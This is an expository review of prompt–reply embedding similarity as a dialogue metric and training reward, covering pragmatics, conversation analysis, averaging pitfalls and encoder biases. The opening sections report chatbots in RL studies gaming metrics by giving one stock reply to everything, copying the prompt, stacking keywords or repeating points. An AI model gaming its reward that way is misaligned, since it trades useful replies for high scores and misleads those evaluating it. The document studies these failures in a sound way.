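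In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to look for flaws in dialogue metrics. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot to maximise each of six metrics on each of three sets of conversations, ran each combination ten times and examined the most successful run. None of the metrics was a plain cosine similarity; they were three versions of USR, two other trained metrics called ATT and MAUDE, and the probability that a language model assigns to the reply.

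In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot ended up giving the same reply to everything. For MAUDE on DailyDialog, that reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", which scored 0.985 on average, against 0.898 for human replies. On one dataset, ATT gave a high score to a string of swear words and asterisks. In three combinations the chatbot mostly copied the conversation, and in the other two it filled a fixed template with words from it.

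Deriu and colleagues also scored plain copying, a strategy that needs no training. It scored higher than the human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations, and only ATT consistently gave it a low score. Repeating the prompt is already known to be the best strategy for maximizing prompt–reply similarity, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot would learn to do this in training.

### Similarity as a training reward

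The closest recent case is *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese model that replies to long posts about personal problems. Part of its reward is 1 if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the post and the reply exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues trained the encoder with counsellors' replies as good examples. The bad examples were replies with the wrong emotion, stock phrases and replies to other posts. None were copies of the post, so a model that returned the user's post as its reply would earn this part of the reward in full.

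Yet human evaluators preferred Empathy-R1 to the other models, ranking it first 44.3% of the time. Several features of the training make copying less likely. The model first learned from 200 human-written answers and then generated only four answers per question, so it may never have produced a copy for the reward to reinforce. Raising the cosine above the threshold also earns no extra reward. If all four answers pass the threshold and have the correct format, they get equal rewards and none becomes more likely. The evaluators' preference can't be credited to the cosine alone, since the training also taught the model to reason through the user's emotions and intentions before answering.

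Without such a cap, a reward for similarity to the input can lead a model to copy it. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes training a model to rewrite sentences so that they are harder to translate. An early version of the reward kept rising as the rewrite's similarity to the original approached 1. The researchers replaced it with a reward for keeping the meaning "without pushing the model to almost copy the input".

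*PEER* (2025), another project on emotional support, goes further and penalizes similarity to the conversation. Its model's replies became increasingly repetitive late in training, so the researchers reduced the reward for replies with a high cosine similarity to earlier turns or to the model's other attempts. They largely exempted very short replies such as "hello", where repetition is natural.

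Embedding similarity can work better as a reward when it compares the reply with a good answer instead of the prompt. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), three LLM judges ranked the explanations from a model trained with a semantic similarity reward highest. The model's Elo rating was 88 points above the baseline's, which means winning about 62% of direct comparisons. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) also rewards a small model for answers close to a stronger model's. These rewards give a score of 1 to a copy of the good answer, while prompt–reply similarity gives that score to a copy of the question.

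Even a sensible target can be optimized too far. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write artificial medical abstracts and rewarded it for their average similarity to a private collection of real ones. An abstract earned no reward if it was the wrong length or if GPT-4o judged that it did not follow its instructions. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the artificial abstracts and tested how well it predicted the next word of real ones.

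| Training text for GPT-2 | Average similarity to the real abstracts | Accuracy at predicting the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts from the untrained model | 0.44 | 33.0% |
| Similarity reward with the second check | 0.47 | 38.3% |
| Similarity reward alone | 0.56 | 36.9% |

Removing the check raised the abstracts' similarity to the real collection but made them less useful. Their average similarity exceeded that of the real abstracts, which was 0.54. Abstracts from a model trained with the reward alone were still better training text for GPT-2 than abstracts from the original model, but they were slightly worse for a second small model, a version of BERT. Xu and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, but it did not solve the problem and kept the model from learning to write like the private collection.

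Models can learn something similar to keyword stacking during training. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model earned rewards for naming the emotions in a video, based on word matching rather than cosine similarity. It learned to produce long lists of emotion words, since each extra word gave it another chance of a match, so the researchers added a length penalty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that writes critiques. When the reward counted how many of a human's points the model had covered, it wrote far too many critiques. When the measure also penalised superfluous points, the model eventually began to repeat the same points.

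Such safeguards are still needed when a model that processes both texts together replaces the cosine. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) uses such a model to estimate, from the source text and the output, the probability that the output is acceptable. Optimising that probability directly can still produce wordy or badly formatted text, so the researchers subtract penalties for length and repetition, give no reward for output that fails a language check, and use the result only as an intermediate stage of training.

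## Good replies that score low

A visitor asks a librarian, "When does the library close on Fridays?", and the librarian says "Six." This fully answers the question without sharing any words with it. Unlike a reply that repeats the prompt, "Six" contains only the missing information and relies on the listener to supply the rest.

Conversation is full of such replies. The examples here are invented.

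| Kind of reply | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | "How many books can I borrow?" | "Six." |
| Ellipsis and pronouns | "Did Maria return both novels?" | "Only the one she'd finished." |
| Indirect answer | "Is he coming?" | "His car is still here." |
| Clarifying question | "What time do you close?" | "Today, or over the holidays?" |
| Admission of ignorance | "Who designed this building?" | "I don't know." |
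| Justified refusal | "What's the caretaker's home address?" | "I can't share that." |
| Condolence | "My father died on Tuesday." | "I'm so sorry." |
| Correction of a false premise | "Which floor is the library's pool on?" | "There isn't one." |
| Useful change of subject | "Then the printer jammed again." | "Your bus leaves in two minutes!" |

Some replies of these kinds are similar to their prompts. "The library doesn't have a pool" corrects the same mistake and would probably score well. "There isn't one" is just as good a reply, but it scores lower because it is less similar to the prompt.

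"I don't know" is also hard to score because it suits almost any question. It is an honest reply from a visitor but poor service from a librarian who could have looked up the answer, and both get the same score because the words are the same.

### Implied meaning and paired turns

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the classic account of how listeners get from "His car is still here" to "probably not yet" or "probably yes". He starts from his cooperative principle, that people normally say what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. More specific maxims follow from it: give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a reply seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an assumption that would make it cooperative after all. Grice calls what the speaker conveys this way an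 implicature.

In Grice's example, a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that he does. That inference requires the ordinary meaning of the words, the situation, the maxims and background knowledge that both people share. An encoder that embeds the reply separately has only the words and whatever general knowledge it learned in training. If the driver had complained about the brakes instead, the same reply would imply that the garage does repairs, but its embedding would be identical.

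Some of Grice's other examples match rows of the table. When someone is asked where a friend lives and says "Somewhere in the South of France", the answer is less precise than the questioner needs. Anything more precise would be a guess, so the speaker implies that they don't know the town. Someone who says "My lips are sealed" openly declines to cooperate. And when a guest at a tea party calls a woman "an old bag", another guest remarks, after an appalled silence, on the delightful weather. The remark works because it is irrelevant, and a reply closer to the insult would have spoiled it.

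Grice thought that real irrelevance of this sort was rare. He also found it very hard to explain how "subjects of conversation are legitimately changed", so his theory explains the tea party example better than the warning about the bus.

Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that works from recordings of everyday talk, links turns by what they do. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks define an adjacency pair as two consecutive turns by different speakers, in a fixed order and of matching types, such as a question and an answer, a greeting and a greeting, or an offer and an acceptance or refusal. Once one speaker has recognisably produced the first part, they should stop, and the other should produce a second part of the same pair. The second turn can do this without sharing any content with the first. Of these pairs, only greetings normally consist of two similar turns.

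A question and its answer can be several turns apart in the transcript. *Polar answers* (Enfield, Stivers and colleagues, 2018) quotes an exchange in Lao, the main language of Laos, in which someone asks who has been collecting bamboo shoots. The listener checks, "In the sack there, you mean?", hears "Yeah", and then answers, "Pok's lot." A measure of prompt–reply similarity would compare "Pok's lot" with "Yeah" instead of with the question it answers, which came three turns earlier.

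### How often people reply this way

Enfield and colleagues recorded informal conversations in 14 languages and looked at how people confirm something when asked a yes–no question. They compared interjections, such as "yeah", "mm-hm" or a nod, with answers that repeat some of the question, such as "John's coming" in reply to "Is John coming?" In 11 of the languages, interjections made up at least 80% of the confirmations. The exceptions were Brazilian Portuguese (63%), ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom in Namibia (51%) and Tzeltal in Mexico (34%).

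Enfield and colleagues propose the explanation that "yeah" only confirms, while repeating the question's words tends to add something, such as a claim to independent knowledge. If so, similarity gives higher scores to a form that speakers of most languages keep for special purposes. It would also tend to score Tzeltal speakers above English speakers whose answers are just as good.

Indirect answers are less common but not unusual. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, cite earlier counts that put indirect answers at 13% in face-to-face and telephone conversations and 27% in a task where one person guides another around a map. They also searched film dialogue and found 6,327 yes–no questions, only 53% of which got a direct answer such as "yes", "no" or "maybe". Some of the remaining replies may have ignored the question. People answer indirectly to be polite, to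 explain a "no", to answer a follow-up question in advance, or because a bare "yes" would mislead.

To study such answers, Louis and colleagues built Circa, a collection of 34,268 questions paired with indirect answers. Crowdworkers wrote yes–no questions for everyday situations, and others answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words. Five more people then judged how the questioner would take each answer, and they were seldom in doubt. After the researchers merged labels such as "probably yes" and "yes", a majority of the judges read 93.5% of the answers as a yes, a no or a conditional yes. All five agreed on 71% of the answers.

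One question in the study by Louis and colleagues was "Want to get some dinner together?" The replies included "Dinner would be lovely" and "I'd rather just go to bed." Both answer the question, but the acceptance reuses the word "dinner" while the refusal brings in a new subject. If that pattern is general, prompt–reply similarity would favor people and chatbots that agree to things. Louis and colleagues did not compute cosine similarities, so this is a guess.

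Some replies don't answer the question. *An overview of the question-response system in American English conversation* (Stivers, 2010) found that in videotaped conversations, 76% of questions got an answer, 19% got some other response, and 5% got none. Not all of the 19% are good replies that deserve a higher score. *A preference for progressivity in interaction* (Stivers and Robinson) argues that an answer is generally preferred to a response such as "I don't know". A low score for "I don't know" is therefore reasonable when the speaker could have answered, but not when they would have had to make something up.

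Even human labelling schemes can fail to separate helpful replies from evasive ones. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) labels "It's ten thirty in the morning" as a "no" to "Can I at least have a drink?" However, its guidelines give a single label to "I don't know", changes of topic, and the reply "Well what's the situation?" to a caller who wants to speak to someone else, because none of them leans towards yes or no. That is sensible for interpreting answers, but as a measure of quality it would score a helpful clarifying question the same as an evasion.

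### Encoders and implied meaning

Encoders recover some implied meaning, but not reliably. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 encoders on a pragmatics benchmark that draws partly on Circa. In one task, the encoder embeds a question together with its accompanying text and selects the candidate meaning with the most similar embedding.

| Method | Correct implied meaning |
|---|---|
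| Random choice | 24.9% |
| Word counts, no encoder | 29.3% |
| BGE-Base | 33.2% |
| BGE-Large | 43.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 50.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 56.0% |

The smaller of OpenAI's two models got the best result, and three encoders built on large language models got only 44% to 48%, so larger models aren't necessarily better at this task. The BGE models are earlier English ones, not BGE-M3. The task is also easier than scoring a conversation, because the candidates include the right interpretation. In a conversation, an encoder has to compare "Is he coming?" with "His car is still here" without being given "He is probably still in the building."

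Models do much better when they learn from labelled examples what a reply means. Louis and colleagues trained versions of BERT to sort Circa's answers into yes, no, conditional yes and in between. In the kinds of situation they had trained on, the models were right 78% to 82% of the time from the answer alone, and 85% to 88% with the question as well. So the words of an indirect answer often reveal its meaning even without the question. But the cosine measures only how close the answer is to the question, and "I'd rather just go to bed" can mean "no" without being close to a question about dinner.

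### New content in good conversations

Reece and colleagues (2023) calculated this similarity for ordinary human conversation. Their CANDOR corpus contains about 850 hours of video calls between strangers in the United States in 2020. They encoded the turns with MPNet and took the cosine between each turn and the partner's previous turn, for more than half a million turns. After each call, the two people rated each other as conversationalists from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the top-rated quarter with the bottom-rated quarter.

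The well-rated speakers added more new content, but not in every turn. Some of their turns stayed close to what their partner had just said, and others moved far from it. In one example, a dull exchange about the temperature is about to stall when the second speaker agrees and then asks "a totally random question" about how often someone from Wisconsin goes to fish fries, and the conversation picks up again.

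Each rating covers a whole call of about half an hour, so it can't show which turns led to it. Well-rated speakers also talked faster and nodded more. For both reasons, the result doesn't prove that distance makes a turn better, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more similarity is always an improvement. An average would also hide the pattern, because a speaker who alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 has the same mean as one who stays at 0.5.

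### Adding the conversation history

One fix is to embed the earlier turns together with the prompt. Suppose the visitor has asked when the library closes on Fridays and now says "And on Sundays?" That prompt doesn't mention a library or closing. Including the earlier turns restores this content, so "The library closes at four" should score higher. The reply "Four" gains much less, because its embedding is still that of a bare number.

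Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, measured the effect of conversation history on a related task, which is to find the passage that answers the latest question in a series. The table shows how often the right passage ranked in the top ten when the conversation had stayed on the same topic and when it had not.

| What the search used | Same topic | New topic |
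|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the whole conversation | 90.8% | 36.3% |
| Keywords from the last question, rewritten to stand alone | 65.7% | 52.8% |
| Encoder, whole conversation | 80.8% | 50.3% |
| Encoder, whole conversation except the last question | 75.5% | 30.2% |

Conversation history helps the keyword search a great deal while the topic stays the same but hurts it when the topic changes. The last row is more worrying, because an encoder that never received the question did almost as well as the full encoder when the topic hadn't changed. Over all the questions, its success rate was 78% of the full encoder's. Training on harder wrong passages raised the full encoder's result for new topics from 50.3% to 63.0%, so better training removes part of the problem. These encoders are older than BGE-M3, and finding a passage is a different task from scoring a reply. Still, a score with the same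 weakness would favour a reply that suits the general subject and ignores what the person has just asked.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the embedding of a conversation points in the direction of the sum of its *n* turns' embeddings, and any two turns have a cosine of *c*. If a reply has a cosine of *x* with the last turn and an average of *y* with the earlier ones, its score is

$$\frac{x+(n-1)\,y}{\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,c\bigr)}}$$

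With five turns and a *c* of 0.5, raising the reply's similarity to the last question by 0.1 adds only 0.026 to the score. An answer with an *x* of 0.6 and a *y* of 0.4 scores 0.57. A remark that suits the earlier turns better than the question, with an *x* of 0.4 and a *y* of 0.5, scores higher, at 0.62. Copying any one of the five turns scores 0.77, so a chatbot could do well by repeating something from several minutes ago. BGE-M3 doesn't simply add up turns, but it may not give the last question more weight. If the opening of a long text counts for more than the rest, as the model's training suggests, the oldest turn, which is often a greeting, would have the most influence.

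Adding the history to the reply as well would give "Four" its context. But then the two texts being compared have most of their content in common. If the history has a cosine of *y* with both the prompt and the reply, and each combined embedding points halfway between its two parts, a pair that originally scored *x* now scores

$$\frac{1+x+2y}{2+2y}$$

When *y* is 0.5, a good reply's score rises from 0.6 to 0.87 and an unrelated reply's score rises from 0.2 to 0.73, so the gap between them shrinks to a third of its original size.

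Comparing the prompt with the prompt and reply joined together is even worse, because an empty reply leaves the prompt unchanged and so scores 1.

Rewriting keeps the focus on the last question. A language model could expand "And on Sundays?" into "When does the library close on Sundays?", and "Four" into "The library closes at four on Sundays." Kim and Kim note that rewriting a question takes time and can lose information. Rewriting the reply also makes it repeat part of the question. "I don't know" becomes "I don't know when the library closes on Sundays", which is far closer to the question but no more useful to the visitor.

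## Ranking chatbots, and ranking them against people

A full explanation in reply to an open question will usually be more similar to its prompt than "yes" is to a yes–no question, so it gets a higher score even when both answers are perfect. This doesn't affect a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, but it matters a great deal when someone averages thousands of scores to decide which chatbot answers best, or whether chatbots answer better than people.

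### What averaging does

Suppose that the score of speaker *A*'s reply to prompt *i* is the sum of two parts. One is a level *o*ᵢ that depends only on the prompt, which BGE-M3's training leaves loosely constrained. The other, *q*, depends on the reply. If speakers *A* and *B* answer the same *n* prompts, the difference between their averages is

$$\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(o_i+q_{Ai})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(o_i+q_{Bi})=\bar{q}_A-\bar{q}_B$$

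The levels cancel, and only the replies affect the ranking. If the speakers answer different prompts, the levels stay in:

$$\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B=(\bar{q}_A-\bar{q}_B)+(\bar{o}_A-\bar{o}_B)$$

The last bracket is the difference between the average levels of the prompts each speaker happened to get. It can easily outweigh the difference between the replies. In this invented example, a typical good answer scores 0.70 for an open question and 0.50 for a yes–no question.

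| Speaker | Average on open questions | Average on yes–no questions | Share of open questions | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.66 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.52 | 30% | 0.58 |

B scores higher on both kinds of question but 0.08 lower overall. A's prompts have an average level 0.10 higher than B's, which hides B's lead of 0.02. If half of each speaker's questions were open, A would average 0.60 and B 0.62. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

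Collecting more replies doesn't correct the error. Suppose each speaker gives 1,000 replies and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then about 0.007, so A's lead is about 12 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. With 100,000 replies each, the wrong conclusion would look even more certain.

Assigning users to chatbots at random makes the opening prompts comparable, but not the later ones, because a chatbot's replies influence what people say next. A chatbot that ends its replies with "Shall I check the holiday hours too?" will often get "Yes please" as the next prompt. A helpful list of holiday hours has little similarity to "Yes please", so making the offer may lower the chatbot's average similarity score relative to a chatbot that never offers anything further.

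### Chatbots and actors with the same questions

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by giving people and chatbots the same prompts. The study tested how closely language models can imitate the actors who play patients in medical training. It used 21 recorded interviews about respiratory complaints, with 1,095 pairs of a clinician's turn and an actor's reply. Ten models played the same patients. Each model had a profile of the patient and the recent conversation, and received the clinician's original lines one at a time.

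The researchers computed the cosine between each of the clinician's lines and the reply to it, and called this measure conversational grounding. They used two encoders, BGE-base-en-v1.5 (an earlier English model from BAAI) and BioClinicalBERT (a version of BERT trained on clinical text).

| Encoder | Actors | Range of the ten models | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base-en-v1.5 | 0.597 | 0.665 to 0.730 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
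| BioClinicalBERT | 0.841 | 0.874 to 0.902 | Mixtral-8x7B |

Treating these averages as a measure of quality would rank the human actors last under every encoder. It would also rank Gemini 2.5 Flash last among the models under BGE, although its grammar and mix of emotions were the closest to the actors'.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues instead treat the actors' average score as the target and describe the models as "over-grounding", meaning that they stick too closely to what the clinician has just said. This makes sense for a training tool, since students need to practise with models that talk like real patients. They state that the scores don't measure the quality of a reply, and that they have not checked any of their automatic measures against the judgement of clinicians, trainers or students.

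A score close to the human average is not a reliable sign of human-like replies either. When similarity is measured with BioClinicalBERT, Mixtral scores closest to the actors, but it used 89.7 words per turn while they used 12.9. Mixtral's replies were also the least similar to the actors' replies to the same questions, and its mix of emotions was the furthest from theirs.

Both encoders score the actors lowest but rank the models differently. Their rankings match much more closely on reference similarity, which compares each model's reply with the actor's. Under both encoders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest and Mixtral lowest. So the disagreement seems to arise mainly when the encoders compare a question with its answer, two texts that are supposed to differ.

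BioClinicalBERT also gives high scores to quite different texts, which makes its scores easy to overrate. A companion study, *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), used it to compare actors' replies with those of 44 virtual patients built on GPT-4o. The average similarity was 0.871, which the study describes as a high degree of semantic overlap. But in the respiratory interviews, the same encoder gave clinicians' questions and actors' answers an average similarity of 0.841. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of interviews, but it makes 0.871 less impressive as a score between two replies.

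### Why the actors scored lower

Length is an obvious suspect, because most of the models talked more than the actors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 words per turn and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0. But GPT-4o averaged only 11.8 words, slightly fewer than the actors' 12.9, and it still scored higher than they did under both encoders. Length alone therefore can't explain the gap. (An average can hide differences, though. If the actors mixed many one-word answers with a few long stories while GPT-4o always gave one medium-length sentence, their averages could match even though their typical replies didn't.)

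The actors also used more interjections, such as "um" and "yeah", averaging 1.12 per turn against 0.48 to 0.96 for the models. These words make up a large part of a short reply and are unrelated to the clinician's question, so they may lower the similarity score. Removing them and scoring the replies again would test this.

Using the original questions also has a drawback, because a clinician's follow-up may refer to something the actor said but the model didn't. This ought to make the task harder for the models, which makes their higher scores more striking. It may also lead them to rely on the wording of the question when the conversation has stopped making sense.

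The gap also appears outside medical interviews. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared sixteen models with people replying to the same turns, and all sixteen models' replies were closer to the preceding turn in both wording and meaning than the people's were. This may be because developers train chatbots to respond directly to the last message, and reusing some of its phrasing is an easy way to do that, but the evidence is mixed. Among eight models compared before and after such training, the overlap in wording rose in four and fell in four. The study also had no baseline of unrelated turns, so it could not separate adapting to the other speaker from staying on the subject.

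### Good flow or redundancy

Researchers have both praised and criticized higher similarity in machine conversation. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models simulate chatroom conversations in which each participant played a different social role. They embedded the turns with BERT-Large and compared them with human chats from the PersonaChat and Topical-Chat collections. For every model, consecutive turns by different speakers were more similar in the simulated chats than in the human ones. OpenAI's o3 and two DeepSeek models were somewhat closer to the human chats than the rest.

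Bian and colleagues interpret the models' higher similarity scores as a sign of redundant conversation. In their example, someone mentions a park in the first turn, and the others keep talking about picnics and relaxing there instead of suggesting other places. Similarity also tended to rise over the first 30 turns as the speakers converged on the same views.

The averages also depended on the conversations' topics and the speakers' roles. Debates had the highest similarity between consecutive turns, and subjects taken from Topical-Chat had the lowest. Similarity was higher when a model had invented the roles than when they came from PersonaChat. A comparison between simulated and human chats therefore partly reflects the choice of topics and roles, much as the invented speakers' averages reflected their questions.

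In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) interpret high similarity as a strength. MimiTalk is a system in which one language model interviews a person while a second model supervises the first. They compared 121 of its interviews with 1,271 interviews conducted by people, taken from MediaSum, a collection of media interviews. The interviewers, interviewees and questions all differed, so the prompt levels would not necessarily cancel. The table gives the average cosine between the interviewer's sentences and the interviewee's.

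| Encoder | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| BERT-base | 0.623 | 0.606 |

Liu and Yu take these differences as evidence that the AI interviews are more coherent. Elsewhere they give much higher figures for the DeBERTa comparison, 0.872 against 0.824, without explaining the discrepancy. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of one of the interviewer's *N* sentences and *y*ⱼ that of one of the interviewee's *M* sentences, their measure is

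$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)$$

This measure compares every sentence by one speaker with every sentence by the other, including sentences half an hour apart. Shuffling the questions and answers would destroy the flow of the interview without changing the result. The measure can therefore show that two people kept to one subject, but not whether each question followed from the last answer.

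Sentences were longer in the AI interviews (24.7 tokens against 18.8 for the interviewees), which could affect the cosine similarities. Liu and Yu also matched the interviews on total length, number of sentences and topic. After matching, the AI interviews had slightly shorter sentences but still had higher average similarity, by 0.018 under DeBERTa, so sentence length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Topic is harder to rule out, because the matching summarised each interview's subject in only three numbers.

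Other parts of the same project provide more evidence about quality. In an early trial, 14 of the 20 people said that the AI's questions felt appropriate and engaging. In a later comparison with ten researchers, the AI interviews drew out technical insights and candid views, while human interviewers were better at bringing out cultural context and emotional nuance, a trade-off that the average cosine does not show.

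### Longer replies

Whether long replies have an advantage depends on the encoder and on the texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. They didn't compare prompts with replies, but the design is useful because the writers and topics stay the same at every length.

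With BGE-base, the encoder from the virtual-patient study, the average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With DeBERTa-v3, which was not trained for sentence similarity, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968. With MPNet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. On answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, BGE's average barely changed with length, and MPNet's fell as texts grew to about 40 words. A developer can't tell in advance whether longer text will raise or lower the scores.

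The likely mechanism on Reddit is that longer texts point more strongly in a direction that all texts share. For BGE, a comment's cosine with the average direction had a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of its length. In the earlier arithmetic for a shared direction, a prompt that pointed more strongly that way raised the score of an unrelated reply from 0.36 to 0.48, but that of a good reply only from 0.68 to 0.72. The formula treats prompt and reply alike, so a longer reply would have the same effect if nothing else about its similarity to the prompt changed. In this example, length raises the scores of the worst replies most, and a reply that started at 0.84 would gain nothing.

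Search models have often shown the opposite preference. Fayyaz and colleagues found that they favour the shorter of two passages when both contain the answer. *BEIR* (2021), a widely used set of search tests, compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained with the cosine or the plain inner product. The cosine model favoured shorter documents on every dataset. The inner-product model mostly retrieved longer ones, since longer documents can have longer vectors, which raise the inner product.

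Even this preference varies. In *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021), all the models were trained with the cosine, but on six datasets the larger ones retrieved longer documents than the smaller ones. On a collection of arguments, the largest model's results were on average twice as long as the smallest model's, but on a collection about COVID-19 they were much shorter. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 examples and found that no part of the embedding was related to length strongly enough to change the cosine much.

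These results are easier to reconcile if similarity depends on the content of the extra words. Adding details of a footballer's childhood makes a passage less similar to a question about his last club. But a reply that grows from "Six" to "The library closes at six on Fridays" becomes more similar to the question, because the extra words repeat its subject. Chatbots often lengthen their replies by repeating the subject in this way. A very long reply can both repeat the subject and drift from it, which may be why Mixtral's replies, by far the longest, had the lowest scores of any model under one encoder but not under the other.

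### Restating the question

Restating the question raises the score, even in a short reply. Asked about chest pain at night, an actor might say "No, not really" and a chatbot "No, I don't have chest pain at night." If the ten models restated questions more often than the actors, that would explain why even the concise GPT-4o scored higher. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues didn't count restatements, so this is a guess.

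Liu and Shu give some idea of how large the effect can be in human conversation. They sampled 192,975 direct replies from two American political forums on Reddit, one for questions to conservatives and one for questions to liberals. They measured how similar each reply was to the comment it answered, and how similar a control was to that same comment. The control was another comment from the same thread, of roughly the same length and by someone with the same politics. Under MPNet, the real reply's cosine similarity was 0.23 higher on average.

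Replies to political opponents were slightly more similar to the comments they answered than replies to people on the same side. The largest difference was 0.017, between conservatives' replies to liberals and liberals' replies to each other. But people often quote an opponent before disagreeing, and 19.5% of replies to opponents contained a quotation, compared with about 14% of other replies. Excluding replies with quotations reduced the difference to 0.009, so nearly half of the apparent difference in engagement came from replies that copied the other person's words.

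Where the repetition occurs may matter too. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed part of them, then measured how much the embedding changed. Changes at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. People and chatbots usually restate a question at the start of a reply, where the repetition would have the most influence. Hesitations such as "Um, well, let me think" often come at the start too.

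### Preference for machine-written text

Search models can also favour machine writing. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that many neural search models rank a passage written by a language model above a human passage with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, suggest that the cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text is usually easier to predict.

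To test this, they had the language model Llama 2 rewrite passages with more or less randomness in its word choice. The less random versions were more predictable (lower in perplexity), and the search model ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. In a further analysis of six models on three datasets, lower perplexity significantly raised the score in ten of the 18 combinations, though the effect was fairly weak. That analysis assumes that machine rewriting affects the score only by changing perplexity. Rewriting can also change a passage's length and vocabulary, so some of the effect may come from those changes.

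Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, confirmed the preference in four search models but traced it to their training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that answer them. Before that training, the model Contriever favoured human text on a set of scientific claims. Its score for putting a correct passage first was 27.7 out of 100 for human passages and 22.7 for machine-written ones. After training, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the search models' own encoders, perplexity agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance, which weakens the perplexity explanation.

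*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test, which compared 13 models on 14 datasets. Models trained mainly on labelled search results favoured machine text on every dataset, and most of the differences were statistically significant. General-purpose encoders gave mixed results. The researchers think search models learn the preference from the ways relevant passages differ from other passages. In MS MARCO, relevant passages tend to be more predictable and use slightly rarer words, and machine-written text shares both tendencies.

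Their training experiment supports this. They trained a BERT model with different kinds of wrong passages and measured its preference on a scale from −1 (only machine text at the top) to 1 (only human text). The average was −0.023 when the wrong passages were all right answers to other queries, and so resembled the right ones in style. It was −0.109 when each query instead had one hard negative chosen from the whole collection. Lengthening the machine-written passages changed the size of the preference in search-trained models but not its direction. BGE-M3's training also used hard negatives, so it could have acquired the same preference, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

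They did test BGE-base-en-v1.5, which favoured machine text on seven datasets and human text on the other seven. Results ranged from −0.150 on financial questions to 0.061 on questions that require two Wikipedia articles, with an average of about −0.01 over all 14 datasets. These tests use search passages rather than spoken replies and measure ranks rather than cosines, but such a small and inconsistent preference is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap that appeared in all ten virtual patients.

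### Significant differences

In a large sample, even a small difference in average similarity can be statistically significant. Suppose the difference between a chatbot's score and an actor's score for the same question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 1,095 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√1,095, or about 0.0045, so an average difference of only 0.01 would be significant at the 5% level. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent, although they come from just 21 interviews.

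Liu and Yu report that AI interviews have significantly higher similarity between speakers under both encoders. If the interview averages in each group follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that a random AI interview has higher similarity than a random human one 57% of the time under DeBERTa and 62% under BERT. The difference may be real, but it is modest, and a significance test cannot show whether it makes for a better interview.

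The clearest example is the virtual-patient study, where the differences among the ten models were highly significant under both BGE and BioClinicalBERT, but the two encoders ranked the models differently. At most one of those rankings can match the models' order of quality, so at least one set of highly significant differences must reflect something other than quality.

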